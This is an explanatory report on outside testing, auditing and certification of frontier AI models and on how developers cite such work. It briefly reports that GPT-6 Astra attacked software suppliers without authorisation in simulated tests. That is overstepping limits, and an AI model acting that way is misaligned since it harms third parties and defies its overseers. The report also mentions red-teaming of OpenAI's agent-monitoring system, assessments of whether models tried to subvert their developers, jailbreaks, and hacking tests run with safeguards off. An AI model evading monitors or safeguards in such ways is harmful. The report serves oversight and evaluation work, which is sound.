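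A few outside evaluators got deeper access to AI companies in 2026. METR worked closely with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and others on a report about what unreleased models could do inside AI companies without being caught or stopped. For part of that work, a red-teamer spent three weeks inside Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*. In July and August, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent three weeks at OpenAI. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that they could read OpenAI's internal code and documents and that they interviewed about a dozen staff. They found several weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents, and OpenAI told them that it had since patched those affecting its production safeguards.

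In November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for longer assessments. The work has only just begun, and Apollo is sending a team of six for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the four claims the team will assess. Two of them are that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions and that models have not tried to do so during internal use. This is much closer to verification than a benchmark run, because Apollo has specific claims to confirm or refute and will see some of the relevant records.

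### Who decides what the public reads

Evaluators and developers usually negotiate confidential contracts one at a time, so outsiders rarely learn what a contract says about scope, access or the right to publish. Outsiders can read the system card, the technical report that a developer publishes with a model, but Brundage and colleagues found that these cards often mention outside testers without explaining what the testers did. Google DeepMind frequently mentioned outside assessments without naming the assessors.

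OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra states that the model is "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" (tricks for getting past a model's safety rules) than its predecessor. It cites offline tests and "rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing" as evidence. The passage doesn't name the external testers, so a reader can't ask them whether they agree that the improvement is significant.

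Where the terms of these reviews are public, they differ in what evaluators can disclose. METR based its 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report partly on an unredacted version, so it could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable. OpenAI's terms in the summer of 2026 were tighter. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. The evaluators couldn't independently disclose those redactions. They said publicly that they hadn't verified the company's fixes and that they expected more transparency in future. UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system* adds that they never meant the pilot to give the public a full view of the system.

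Apollo's terms, as thezvi reports them, fall somewhere in between. Apollo will publish two reports, including a list of the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can confirm it another way. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal.

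That right to report a gap matters because readers who know something is missing can give the conclusion less weight. Without that disclosure, they cannot tell whether the evaluators found nothing more or had to leave something out.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At each level above the first, the auditor checks something it took on trust at the level below.

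An AAL-1 audit, which the paper calls limited assurance, usually takes a few weeks to a few months and covers one system. The auditor can query several versions of the model, read their written reasoning, and switch safety filters on and off. It also gets some internal documents and talks to a few key staff. It accepts most of what the company says without checking it, including how the company trained the model. If the Wexcombe Institute audited Alder 4 at this level, it might conclude that it found no evidence, in three weeks of testing, that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. It couldn't rule out an ability that only more skilful elicitation would reveal, or a more dangerous model that the company hasn't mentioned. The paper says that some other professions wouldn't call this an audit. It very roughly estimates the price at $300,000 to $600,000.

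At AAL-2, moderate assurance, the auditor spends months and draws its conclusions mainly from evidence it has gathered itself. It gets gray-box access, samples of training logs, records of past decisions and incidents, and the company's full safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe. It interviews staff in several departments to find out whether they follow the company's policies. It also repeats some of the company's tests and checks that the model it examined is the one customers are using. Wexcombe could then state that it had reproduced the developer's results and that the developer had followed its own release procedure for Alder 4. It would still be assuming that its samples were representative and that nobody was deceiving it. The auditor would probably catch a company that was careless or cherry-picked its test results, but might miss one running a secret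 project. The estimated price is $1 million or more.

AAL-3, high assurance, is closer to permanent supervision. Several auditors work with the company over years, with white-box access to every model and the authority to investigate anything. Their funding must come from outside the company. They follow major training runs and releases as they happen, and they check how the company uses its computing power to spot undisclosed runs. They could conclude that the company had carried out no secret training run above an agreed size. That conclusion would still depend on trust that the monitoring equipment works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent.

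AAL-4, very high assurance, is for readers who assume that the company will cheat if it can. Brundage and colleagues borrow from arms control and intend this level for uses such as checking an agreement between the United States and China. Separate teams make unannounced inspections, test hardware for tampering, and rely on logs that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. The teams could conclude that a company had kept to agreed limits even if it had tried hard to evade them. Readers must still trust that nobody has invented a wholly new way to cheat or found an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography.

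The paper describes AAL-1 as "the peak of current practices in AI" and counts METR's review of Anthropic's risk report among the first audits to reach it. It recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for leading companies. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. The paper estimates that they might become feasible in early and late 2027 respectively if serious investment begins soon, but marks both dates as uncertain.

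That judgement dates from January 2026, and the highest level reached may have risen a little since, because Apollo's assessment at OpenAI looks more like AAL-2 in its length and access. But the assessment concentrates on one kind of risk, while an AAL-2 audit would also look at the company's practices more broadly. Most claims that an outsider "tested" a model probably refer to work below AAL-1, because most evaluators never get the non-public information that even AAL-1 requires.

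### One test and the sentences it supports

On 1 December 2026 UK AISI published the results of its hardest hacking test so far. The institute had built a simulated network called Zero Energy, which belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike in earlier simulations, the institute did not plant a route for the attacker to find. Each model's only goal was to obtain the credential that controls the research part of the network, and the institute gave it no hints.

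GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated fault stopped its twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median cost per success of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

The institute attached a long list of conditions to these results. They come from Help Net Security's account and from Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*:

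- The models' cyber safeguards were off.
- The network ran automated protection software, but no person or AI was watching for intruders or responding to them.
- A setup error let the models reach internal systems from the start, though without login details. The institute calls this a position of "assumed compromise" and plans to correct it.
- One group of Windows security features was off because it worked badly in the simulation.
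- The systems had only the security updates available before September 2026.
- The network was small, with no real users and no cloud services to manage logins, which is unusual for a company today.
- The models had no internet access.

Most of these conditions made the attack easier than it would be in practice, though the lack of internet access may have made it harder. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute regards the results as a minimum for what the models can do. That seems right for networks like this one, but the models might do worse against a company with a security team.

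"Every completed run" also sounds more conclusive than 12 runs can be. By the same reasoning as for the hospital summaries, 12 successes in 12 runs show, at 95% confidence, only that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeds at least 78% of the time under these conditions, since 0.78¹² is about 0.05. For GPT-6 Astra, with 11 runs, the figure is 76%, and even these lower bounds are alarming.

Here is how the result bears on some sentences that a developer, a journalist or a seller of security software might want to publish:

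| Sentence | Does the result support it? |
|---|---|
| "With its safeguards off, GPT-6.2 Astra took over a simulated hardened network in all 12 runs." | Yes, though a careful writer would add that it started with internal access and faced no human defenders |
| "GPT-6.2 Astra can break into any company." | No. The test covered one small simulated network |
| "Anyone with a subscription can use GPT-6.2 Astra to take over a company's network." | No. The public version has safeguards |
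| "GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards prevent cyberattacks." | No. The safeguards were off, so the test produced no evidence about them |
| "GPT-5.6 Sol can't compromise a hardened network." | No. It failed under one setup, and a larger budget or better tools might change that |
| "The UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra." | Yes, but many readers would think that the model had passed |

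The last sentence would cause the most trouble, because it is accurate. The Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that OpenAI pointed out that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the released model has stricter safeguards. The statement is a fair reply in that context, but in an advertisement it would present one of the most worrying test results of the year as a recommendation. The institute published its result about two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale, so early customers who read such an advertisement couldn't have looked it up.

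OpenAI could fairly cite the test to support a less flattering claim, its rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber risk. The Romanian news site CursDeGuvernare reports in *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* that the institute's findings support that rating. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach the Critical level by devising and carrying out new attack strategies from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a broad goal. The Zero Energy runs fit this quite well, except that the setup error let the models skip part of the beginning.

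An earlier finding on the same model shows how quickly a reassuring statement can go out of date. Irregular, a private company that tests models' hacking abilities, assessed GPT-6 Astra in September. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* warned of meaningful risk to real systems, but added that the capabilities observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This doesn't strictly conflict with the December finding, since Irregular may have meant something tougher by "fully hardened" and may have given the model a different budget or starting point. Still, a developer that quoted that line accurately in September would have left its readers badly prepared for the December finding.

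A finding may not hold for the next version of the same model. UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview before release, and later received a newer checkpoint (a version saved later in development). The newer checkpoint did better, and was the first model to complete both simulated networks the institute was using at the time.

### What evaluators say about the use of their names

Evaluators publish many warnings, nearly all about how to interpret their results. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states near the top that the results "do not reflect performance where safeguards are engaged". Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, the British agency that helped AISI design the network, was firmer, writing that the results "should not be read as proof" that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today.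 Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes him as adding that they are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

These warnings would help someone who wanted to challenge an exaggerated claim. But none of them covers how a developer may use the evaluator's name, and none states outright that testing is not approval. Evaluators don't seem to publish such statements routinely. Their contracts may well restrict the use of their names, but that doesn't help a customer who sees "independently tested" in a launch post and can't read the contract. The law on endorsements may help that customer, but an evaluator could help sooner with one sentence on its website saying that testing is not approval.

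When an evaluator publishes its own findings, customers can at least compare them with the developer's. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra praised the model for "exercising care, respecting task boundaries, and communicating transparently", as Gooding notes in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. On 28 September UK AISI reported under its own name that, in simulations, the model attacked software suppliers without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Both statements could be true, since a model may keep within bounds more often in general but less often in one kind of test, and a customer would want to know about both.

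### Voluntary testing, on the developer's terms

The best argument for voluntary testing is that it finds faults that developers then fix. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a case from July 2025. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user, and later attacked the released version. It found two new vulnerabilities that, in some circumstances, could have let a skilled attacker control the systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI's experts, who had learned about the product's design through early access, first thought that nobody could exploit the flaws but changed their minds after more analysis. It is easier for a law to force a company to hand over a model than to force its engineers to help evaluators understand how it works.

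The British government makes a similar case for UK AISI, which works with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere under those companies' broader agreements with the government. In December 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* announced that the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold improvement. The institute worked with companies on these safeguards, but the companies also had their own reasons to strengthen them, so the figure doesn't show how much the testing contributed. The institute still found a way to bypass the safeguards of every system it tested.

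Critics object that the developer decides what outside evaluators see, when they see it and what they may publish. *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, 2025) described the growing closeness between developers and testing bodies as part of an attempt to avoid strict British and American rules. No rules then required the companies to share their models. Developers have a legitimate worry that an evaluator could carry their secrets to a rival. The Straits Times reported that at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, staff accompanied the two visiting researchers on site, and the researchers worked on company devices that never left the building. Such precautions protect secrets without affecting what the researchers may conclude. The ban on disclosing redactions is harder to justify as a way to protect secrets, because an evaluator can reveal that something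 is missing without revealing what it is.

A company can also change voluntary terms after getting credit for them. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators the same access as employees. The November agreements give assessors "some of the same internal resources" that OpenAI's researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs. thezvi welcomes these voluntary agreements and considers OpenAI's chosen partners credible, but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise.

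Because testing is voluntary, outside evaluators also learn most about the companies that agree to it. In the survey by Brundage and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic had lasting relationships with outside evaluators, while Meta, Mistral and xAI took part less consistently. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside testing of a Chinese system before its release. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to get independent evaluations if they can find qualified assessors, but signing is voluntary. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, evaluators can test the model without being invited. UK AISI tested the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro for hacking ability and found they performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier.

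## When does a certificate, seal or endorsement deserve trust?

A certifier draws a conclusion for buyers, whereas outside evaluators mostly just report what they measured. A certificate saves buyers a lot of reading, but it means relying on several organisations that most buyers have never heard of.

### The chain behind a certificate

Suppose Alder's developer wants a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, published in December 2023. ISO and IEC write standards but don't certify anyone, so the developer hires a certification body, usually a private company. Its auditors first read the developer's documents to see whether the developer is ready. In a second stage, they interview staff and check a sample of records to see whether people do what the documents require.

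The certificate normally lasts three years. About once a year, the certifier does a surveillance audit of only part of the system, and it does a fuller audit before renewing. If the developer no longer meets the standard, or won't let the auditors in, the certifier is supposed to suspend the certificate and eventually withdraw it.

An accreditation body, such as ANAB in the US or UKAS in Britain, checks the certifier by reviewing its files and watching some of its auditors at work. Since 2025 a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has set out what certifiers need in order to audit AI management systems. But ISO/IEC 42001 does not prevent unaccredited firms from issuing certificates. A careful buyer would look for the accreditation body's mark and confirm that the certificate is still valid. The buyer would also read the scope statement, because a certificate may cover only one office or one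 product line.

The developer chooses and pays the certifier, and the certifier pays the accreditation body. This creates a conflict of interest, since a certifier that fails a client may lose several years of fees. But the certifier also has a reputation and an accreditation to protect. The best evidence on which pressure is stronger comes from outside AI.

### What the AI certificates cover

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines a company uses to run part of its business. The company must assess the risks of its AI work and how that work is likely to affect people, keep records, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists 38 controls, and the company may leave some out if it explains why.

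The standard contains no benchmark and no maximum failure rate. An auditor might ask whether Alder's developer has a procedure for deciding when a model is ready for release, and whether it followed that procedure with Alder 4. The auditor wouldn't test whether Alder 4 can help someone build a weapon. A developer could probably meet the standard with a procedure that allows a lot of risk.

The certificate is still useful because it gives some outside support to process claims, which evaluators seldom check. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for accredited certifiers of management systems, bars clients from putting the certification mark on a product or using it to suggest that a product conforms. Anthropic made a proper claim about the company when it announced in January 2025 that it had obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from an accredited certifier. It would be improper to claim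 that a model is certified, as in "Alder 4 is ISO/IEC 42001 certified".

AIUC-1, a standard launched in 2025 by a start-up called the AI Underwriting Company, comes closer to certifying a product. It applies to AI agents that businesses buy, such as customer-service bots, and covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. An outside auditor reviews the vendor's controls, and testers attack the agent to see whether it leaks data, makes things up or takes actions it shouldn't. The vendor must repeat the technical tests at least every three months and renew the certificate every year, which suits software that changes often.

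An AIUC-1 certificate applies to an agent as one vendor has set it up, so it is weak evidence about the underlying model, which another company may have built and which may behave differently with other tools and instructions. The AI Underwriting Company also sells insurance for agents, so it loses money if certified agents fail, but it gains customers if certificates are easy to get. Two of its staff helped write the auditing proposal by Brundage and colleagues. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of failure rates in certified and uncertified agents.

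| Certificate or report | What the checker examines | A claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 | How an organisation manages information security | "We have a working system for managing security risks" |
| SOC 2 Type 2 | Whether a company's chosen security controls worked over a period of months | "These controls worked from January to June" |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages its AI work | "We have a procedure for assessing AI risks, and we follow it" |
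| AIUC-1 | One AI agent and the vendor's controls around it | "This agent met the standard when testers last attacked it" |

### When the audited firm picks the auditor

The best experiment on the conflict of interest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting plants had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator on a two-year trial covering 473 plants. Half stayed in the existing system. For the other half, the researchers changed four things:

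- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat fee from a central pool.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, they paid more to auditors whose readings matched those repeat measurements.

The repeat measurements, or backchecks, also showed that the existing audits were unreliable. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit, but 59% of the backchecks were over it. Auditors' readings clustered suspiciously just below the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

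The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so it is unlikely that the reformed half simply got more honest auditors. The plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest sites, where the owners had the most to fear from an accurate report.

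The trial can't show which reform mattered most, because the researchers introduced them as a package. They thought some would do little alone. For instance, a central pool doesn't help much if plants can still shop for a lenient auditor. There is some evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped, since reported pollution in the reformed group jumped just when that pay began, but the researchers didn't randomise the timing.

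Gujarat's old audit system produced false readings despite its safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. Audit prices were a better clue to the problem. Plants outside the reformed group paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, less than it would have cost to take and analyse the samples properly. The trial's fee was 45,000 rupees. A buyer looking at an AI certificate could similarly ask whether its price and turnaround time are enough for the work it is supposed to represent.

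Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to other sectors. AI looks harder to check in one respect, because no instrument measures a company's safety culture the way a probe measures particles. A backcheck also works only if the thing being tested hasn't changed since the first test. A plant's emissions may be similar ten days later, but a developer may have updated its model by then. However, a developer can save an exact copy of the model for the second tester, which a plant cannot do with its emissions.

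### Seals that attract the wrong applicants

Even an honest certifier's seal can mislead if its standard is easy to meet, because the companies with the most to gain from looking trustworthy are often untrustworthy. Economists call this adverse selection. Edelman (2009) tested for it in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, using TRUSTe, a company whose privacy seal appeared on many popular websites.

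For a seal to raise a sensible visitor's confidence in a site, trustworthy sites have to be likelier to hold it than untrustworthy ones:

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically, to judge which sites were trustworthy. SiteAdvisor's software signed up with single-use email addresses and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed each site's downloads on a virtual computer and scanned for spyware. Among about half a million popular sites, 50 of the 924 with a TRUSTe seal (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the sites without one. In terms of the inequality above, 0.17% of trustworthy sites had the seal and 0.38% of untrustworthy sites did, so seeing the seal should have made visitors trust a site slightly less.

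The pattern held when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type, and when he looked only at sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms. It also seems to have developed over time. None of the 61 sites on TRUSTe's list in July 1998 were untrustworthy by his measure, but 3.4% of the 1,554 on the list in January 2006 were. This trend is less certain than the pattern itself, because he had to assume that sites' behaviour hadn't changed in between.

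TRUSTe (2006) disputed an early version of Edelman's study, replying that 12% of applicants didn't earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. Both claims could be true and still do little to rebut the study if the applicants were worse than average to begin with. A better objection is that Edelman measured conduct that TRUSTe didn't certify. TRUSTe's privacy rules didn't restrict spyware, and a site could send people hundreds of emails a week and keep its seal. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which he disclosed. But visitors probably took the seal as a general sign of good conduct, and TRUSTe's own sales material promoted it as a way to build their confidence, even though its terms forbade users to rely on its certifications.

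BBBOnLine, a rival privacy seal, had stricter requirements. Applicants had to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Only 3 of the 287 BBBOnLine sites in the sample were untrustworthy, compared with about seven expected at the rate for other sites. Chance alone would produce three or fewer about 7% of the time, so this is encouraging but weak evidence. The stricter checks took longer, applications piled up, and the Better Business Bureau later closed the programme to new applicants. AI certifiers may well face the same trade-off between careful checking and the number of customers they can serve.

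The FTC alleged that, between 2006 and January 2013, TRUSTe also skipped more than 1,000 of the annual recertifications it had promised on its website. It had also let clients keep calling it a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. TRUSTe settled in 2014 without admitting wrongdoing and paid $200,000 (Los Angeles Times, *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers*, 2014). That is less than $200 per missed review, when a seal could cost a site up to $7,999 a year.

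The FTC accused TRUSTe of making false claims about its own process and status, which was much easier to prove than a charge of certifying bad sites would have been. The final order, which the FTC approved in March 2015 (FTC, 2015), prohibits TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process and from giving other companies the means to do so. It doesn't set a standard for how strict a privacy seal has to be.

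### Checking what the applicant submits

In 2009 and 2010 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, submitted 20 products that didn't exist to Energy Star, the government's label for energy-efficient products. GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) describes how investigators invented four manufacturers and gave them websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones. The programme approved 15 of the products, rejected two and hadn't answered on the other three when the investigation ended.

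One approved product was a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. The numbers on its form were plausible, and officials thought that nobody had read the description. Another was an air cleaner shown on its maker's website as a space heater with a feather duster attached. When an official asked whether a dehumidifier's remarkable efficiency figure was correct, the programme accepted the investigators' emailed confirmation.

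The programme required independent verification for only four of the 20 products. Of the other 16, it approved 14 and rejected none. Of the four, it rejected a light bulb and a ventilating fan. It rejected the fan after officials contacted the testing organisation named in the application and learned that the organisation had never seen the product. The air cleaner also had to meet an outside laboratory's safety standard, but officials took the applicant's word that it did. The programme did not answer the application for the fourth product. Four cases are very few, but they suggest that requiring third-party tests does little unless somebody contacts the third party.

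GAO didn't examine checks on products already in shops, and competitors did some of that checking. After rivals complained about how LG Electronics tested its refrigerators, the Department of Energy agreed on test methods with the company and later ordered it to remove the label from some models.

The programme now requires a recognised laboratory to test each product and a recognised certifier to review the results before the product can carry the label, according to ENERGY STAR's *Third-Party Certification*. Certifiers also arrange repeat tests of at least 10% of certified basic models. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) may nominate up to half of the products for these tests, and certifiers pick the rest at random. ENERGY STAR reports that 94% of the nearly 2,000 products tested in 2019 passed. This result isn't directly comparable with GAO's, because GAO submitted imaginary products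 and the 2019 tests used real ones. If the EPA nominated products it had doubts about, the failure rate across the whole market may have been below 6%.

A certifier that checks a company's quality system but not its products can miss fraud, as happened with breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality system, which allowed PIP to sell the implants across Europe. At least 300,000 women around the world received them. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons noticed that the implants ruptured unusually often.

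TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's 2017 judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*. The certifier never ordered tests of the implants or inspected PIP's business records. The patient who brought the case argued that checking delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP wasn't using the approved gel. The court held that the law at the time didn't generally require a certifier to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, but did require it to take all necessary steps once it had evidence that a device might not comply. The EU has since required unannounced audits of medical device makers at least once every five years.

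TÜV Rheinland maintained that PIP had deceived it, and PIP did hide the industrial silicone from the auditors. But a certifier isn't much use if it can't detect deception. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor is in a similar position, examining a management system on visits arranged in advance. The closest equivalent to PIP's invoices may be a developer's logs of its computing jobs, which an auditor could use to check whether the developer had run the safety tests described in its documents.

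### What separated the better schemes from the worse

Who pays the certifier matters, but probably doesn't determine on its own whether a certificate deserves trust. BBBOnLine charged applicants up to $7,000 a year, nearly as much as TRUSTe, and still seems to have had better members. Manufacturers hire the laboratories and certifiers that now check Energy Star products. Gujarat took away plants' control over choosing and paying their auditors, with impressive results, but it introduced surprise backchecks at the same time, so the results can't be attributed to the payment change alone.

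The more consistent difference is whether somebody checks the work using evidence the applicant doesn't control. The Gujarat engineers took their own readings, and Energy Star's testers now take products off retailers' shelves. TRUSTe relied largely on sites' accounts of themselves, the old Energy Star relied on manufacturers' forms, and TÜV Rheinland saw what PIP had prepared for its visits. For AI, this would mean having a second team repeat the work on some models or claims chosen at random after certification, preferably without telling the first team which ones. Current AI certificates mostly rely on scheduled visits and tests, though an outsider can buy access to a commercial agent and test it as a customer.

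The number of certificates a certifier has withdrawn is hard to interpret. Few withdrawals could mean that nearly everyone complies or that nobody checks. Edelman found that TRUSTe had revoked only two certifications in its first ten years. TRUSTe's handling of complaints suggests the second explanation, since it received 3,416 from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none required a member to change its practices, let alone lose its seal. A buyer comparing AI certifiers could ask each how many certificates it has suspended and why. A certifier that has never suspended one should be able to describe how it looks for problems.

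Brundage and colleagues draw similar lessons for AI auditing. They want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and contracts to include standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. People moving between auditors and AI companies would have to wait before starting the new job. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the accountants of US public companies, with the power to revoke accreditation. Gujarat's regulator already had a similar power, which is some reason for caution. Licensing auditors might achieve little without random backchecks, which would give such a body evidence to act on.

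### Allegations of rubber-stamped security reports

In March 2026 an anonymous former client accused Delve, a start-up that helps companies obtain security certificates, of faking much of the process. Delve had been valued at $300 million, according to The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper. DeepDelver's *Delve* (2026), the former client's account, alleges that the company fabricated evidence and wrote auditors' conclusions for them. It also alleges that the supposedly American auditors were Indian "certification mills" behind empty US companies. The allegations concern both ISO/IEC 27001 certificates and SOC 2 reports, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's security controls (IANS, *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance*, 2026).

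Delve denied the allegations. According to TechInformed, the company said that it doesn't conduct audits, that only independent licensed auditors issue the final reports, and that customers can bring their own auditor or pick one from Delve's network. Delve later offered customers free re-audits and security tests.

Given Delve's reply, the main issue is whether the auditors in its network are independent. An auditor who gets most of its work through one platform has a reason to please the company that runs it, even if each customer signs its own contract with the auditor. This is the old Gujarat arrangement with a middleman, and a customer who wants a quick certificate has little reason to object.

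The dispute soon involved LiteLLM, an AI company whose software lets businesses send requests to different AI models. Malware hit LiteLLM that same month. Its website advertised SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 certification, which press reports traced to Delve. In *LiteLLM + Vanta*, chief executive Dholakia announced that the company would get recertified with help from Vanta, a Delve competitor, and was looking for independent auditors.

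A well-run company with a genuine certificate can still suffer an attack, so the malware doesn't prove that LiteLLM's certificates were worthless. But LiteLLM's customers had no simple way to tell a careful audit from a perfunctory one, since both result in the same line on a website.

### The law on misusing seals and endorsements

IANS warns that companies may bear the legal consequences of relying on certificates that turn out to be flawed. In the US this follows from the ordinary test for deception, which doesn't require the FTC to prove intent. A developer that advertises a worthless certificate in good faith may still have misled its customers. Its good faith would probably affect the penalty more than whether it broke the law.

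The FTC's Endorsement Guides call for genuine tests behind an outside organisation's approval. They also allow an advertiser to use an expert's endorsement only while it has good reason to believe that the expert still holds the same view. A material change to the product is one reason to check with the expert again. This could become demanding for a developer that updates its model every few weeks. An advertisement that quotes an expert's praise for Alder 4 in March might need fresh confirmation by May.

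The Guides don't have the force of law, so the FTC has to prove deception under the FTC Act. The FTC's 2024 rule on fake reviews and testimonials is binding and, among other things, forbids a business from passing off an organisation it controls as an independent source of reviews or opinions about its products. The FTC can seek civil penalties for knowing violations. If Alder's developer secretly ran the Wexcombe Institute and presented the institute's verdict on Alder 4 as independent, the developer could face those penalties.

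Trademark law gives certifiers a reason to police their seals. Under the US Lanham Act, a certifier can lose the registration of its certification mark if it fails to control how others use the mark, or if it sells the kind of product it certifies.

An annex to the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive lists practices that are illegal in all circumstances, so an authority needn't show that they affected anyone's decision. They include displaying a trust mark or quality mark without the necessary authorisation and falsely claiming that a public or private body has approved, endorsed or authorised a product. The second ban also covers a company that has a real approval but breaks its terms, so it could apply to a developer that uses an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to vouch for a model.

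The claim "The UK's AI Security Institute tested our model" probably breaks neither ban if it is true, because testing isn't approval. To challenge it, an authority would have to use the directive's general ban on misleading statements. The directive protects only consumers, while most AI certificates are aimed at business customers, who have to rely on separate and generally weaker rules on misleading advertising.

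Both EU bans cover the misuse of a seal but don't regulate what it must certify. The EU is stricter about environmental claims. Since 27 September 2026, a company may show consumers a sustainability label only if a public authority set it up or it is based on a certification scheme with published requirements. An independent third party must monitor compliance with the scheme, which must provide for suspending or withdrawing the label. No such rule covers AI safety labels, so a group of developers could design a "Responsible AI" seal, award it to themselves under their own lenient terms, and display it without breaking the ban on unauthorised marks.

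## Can claims be checked before they are published?

An AI developer can put a seal on its website or write "independently tested" in a launch post without showing the wording to anyone outside the company. Commercials on British television, by contrast, must first go through Clearcast, a pre-clearance body that reads the script, asks for evidence and watches the finished film before it airs.

### From script to screen

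Suppose Alder's developer wants to advertise Alder 4 on British television. In its guide for advertisers, Clearcast describes three stages.

The developer's advertising agency uploads a script to Clearcast with evidence for its claims. The agency may skip this stage, but then it risks paying for a film that no channel will show. Two Clearcast employees read the script, and the first sends any advanced scientific or technical claims to an outside consultant. The agency usually hears back within three working days, but using a consultant adds at least a week because the consultants are part-time freelancers. If Clearcast wants changes, the agency submits a new script.

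Next, the agency sends in a rough cut. Clearcast staff watch it at a daily meeting and check, among other things, that the small print is legible and stays on screen long enough. They can reject the film, or approve it with a restriction such as "only after 9pm".

Finally, the agency uploads the version for broadcast. Software checks it for flashing images that could cause seizures, and staff give the final approval. Clearcast clears the exact file that the channels will air, so nobody can alter the advertisement afterwards. An agency that disagrees with a decision can appeal to senior staff and then to a committee of broadcasters.

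Much of the work is narrowing claims. In 2021 the supermarket chain Sainsbury's wanted to advertise with the line "What's better for you is better for the planet too." But a general claim about a food's health benefits had to come with an officially authorised health claim for that food. The advertisement also couldn't call something better for the planet without explaining what it was better than and why.

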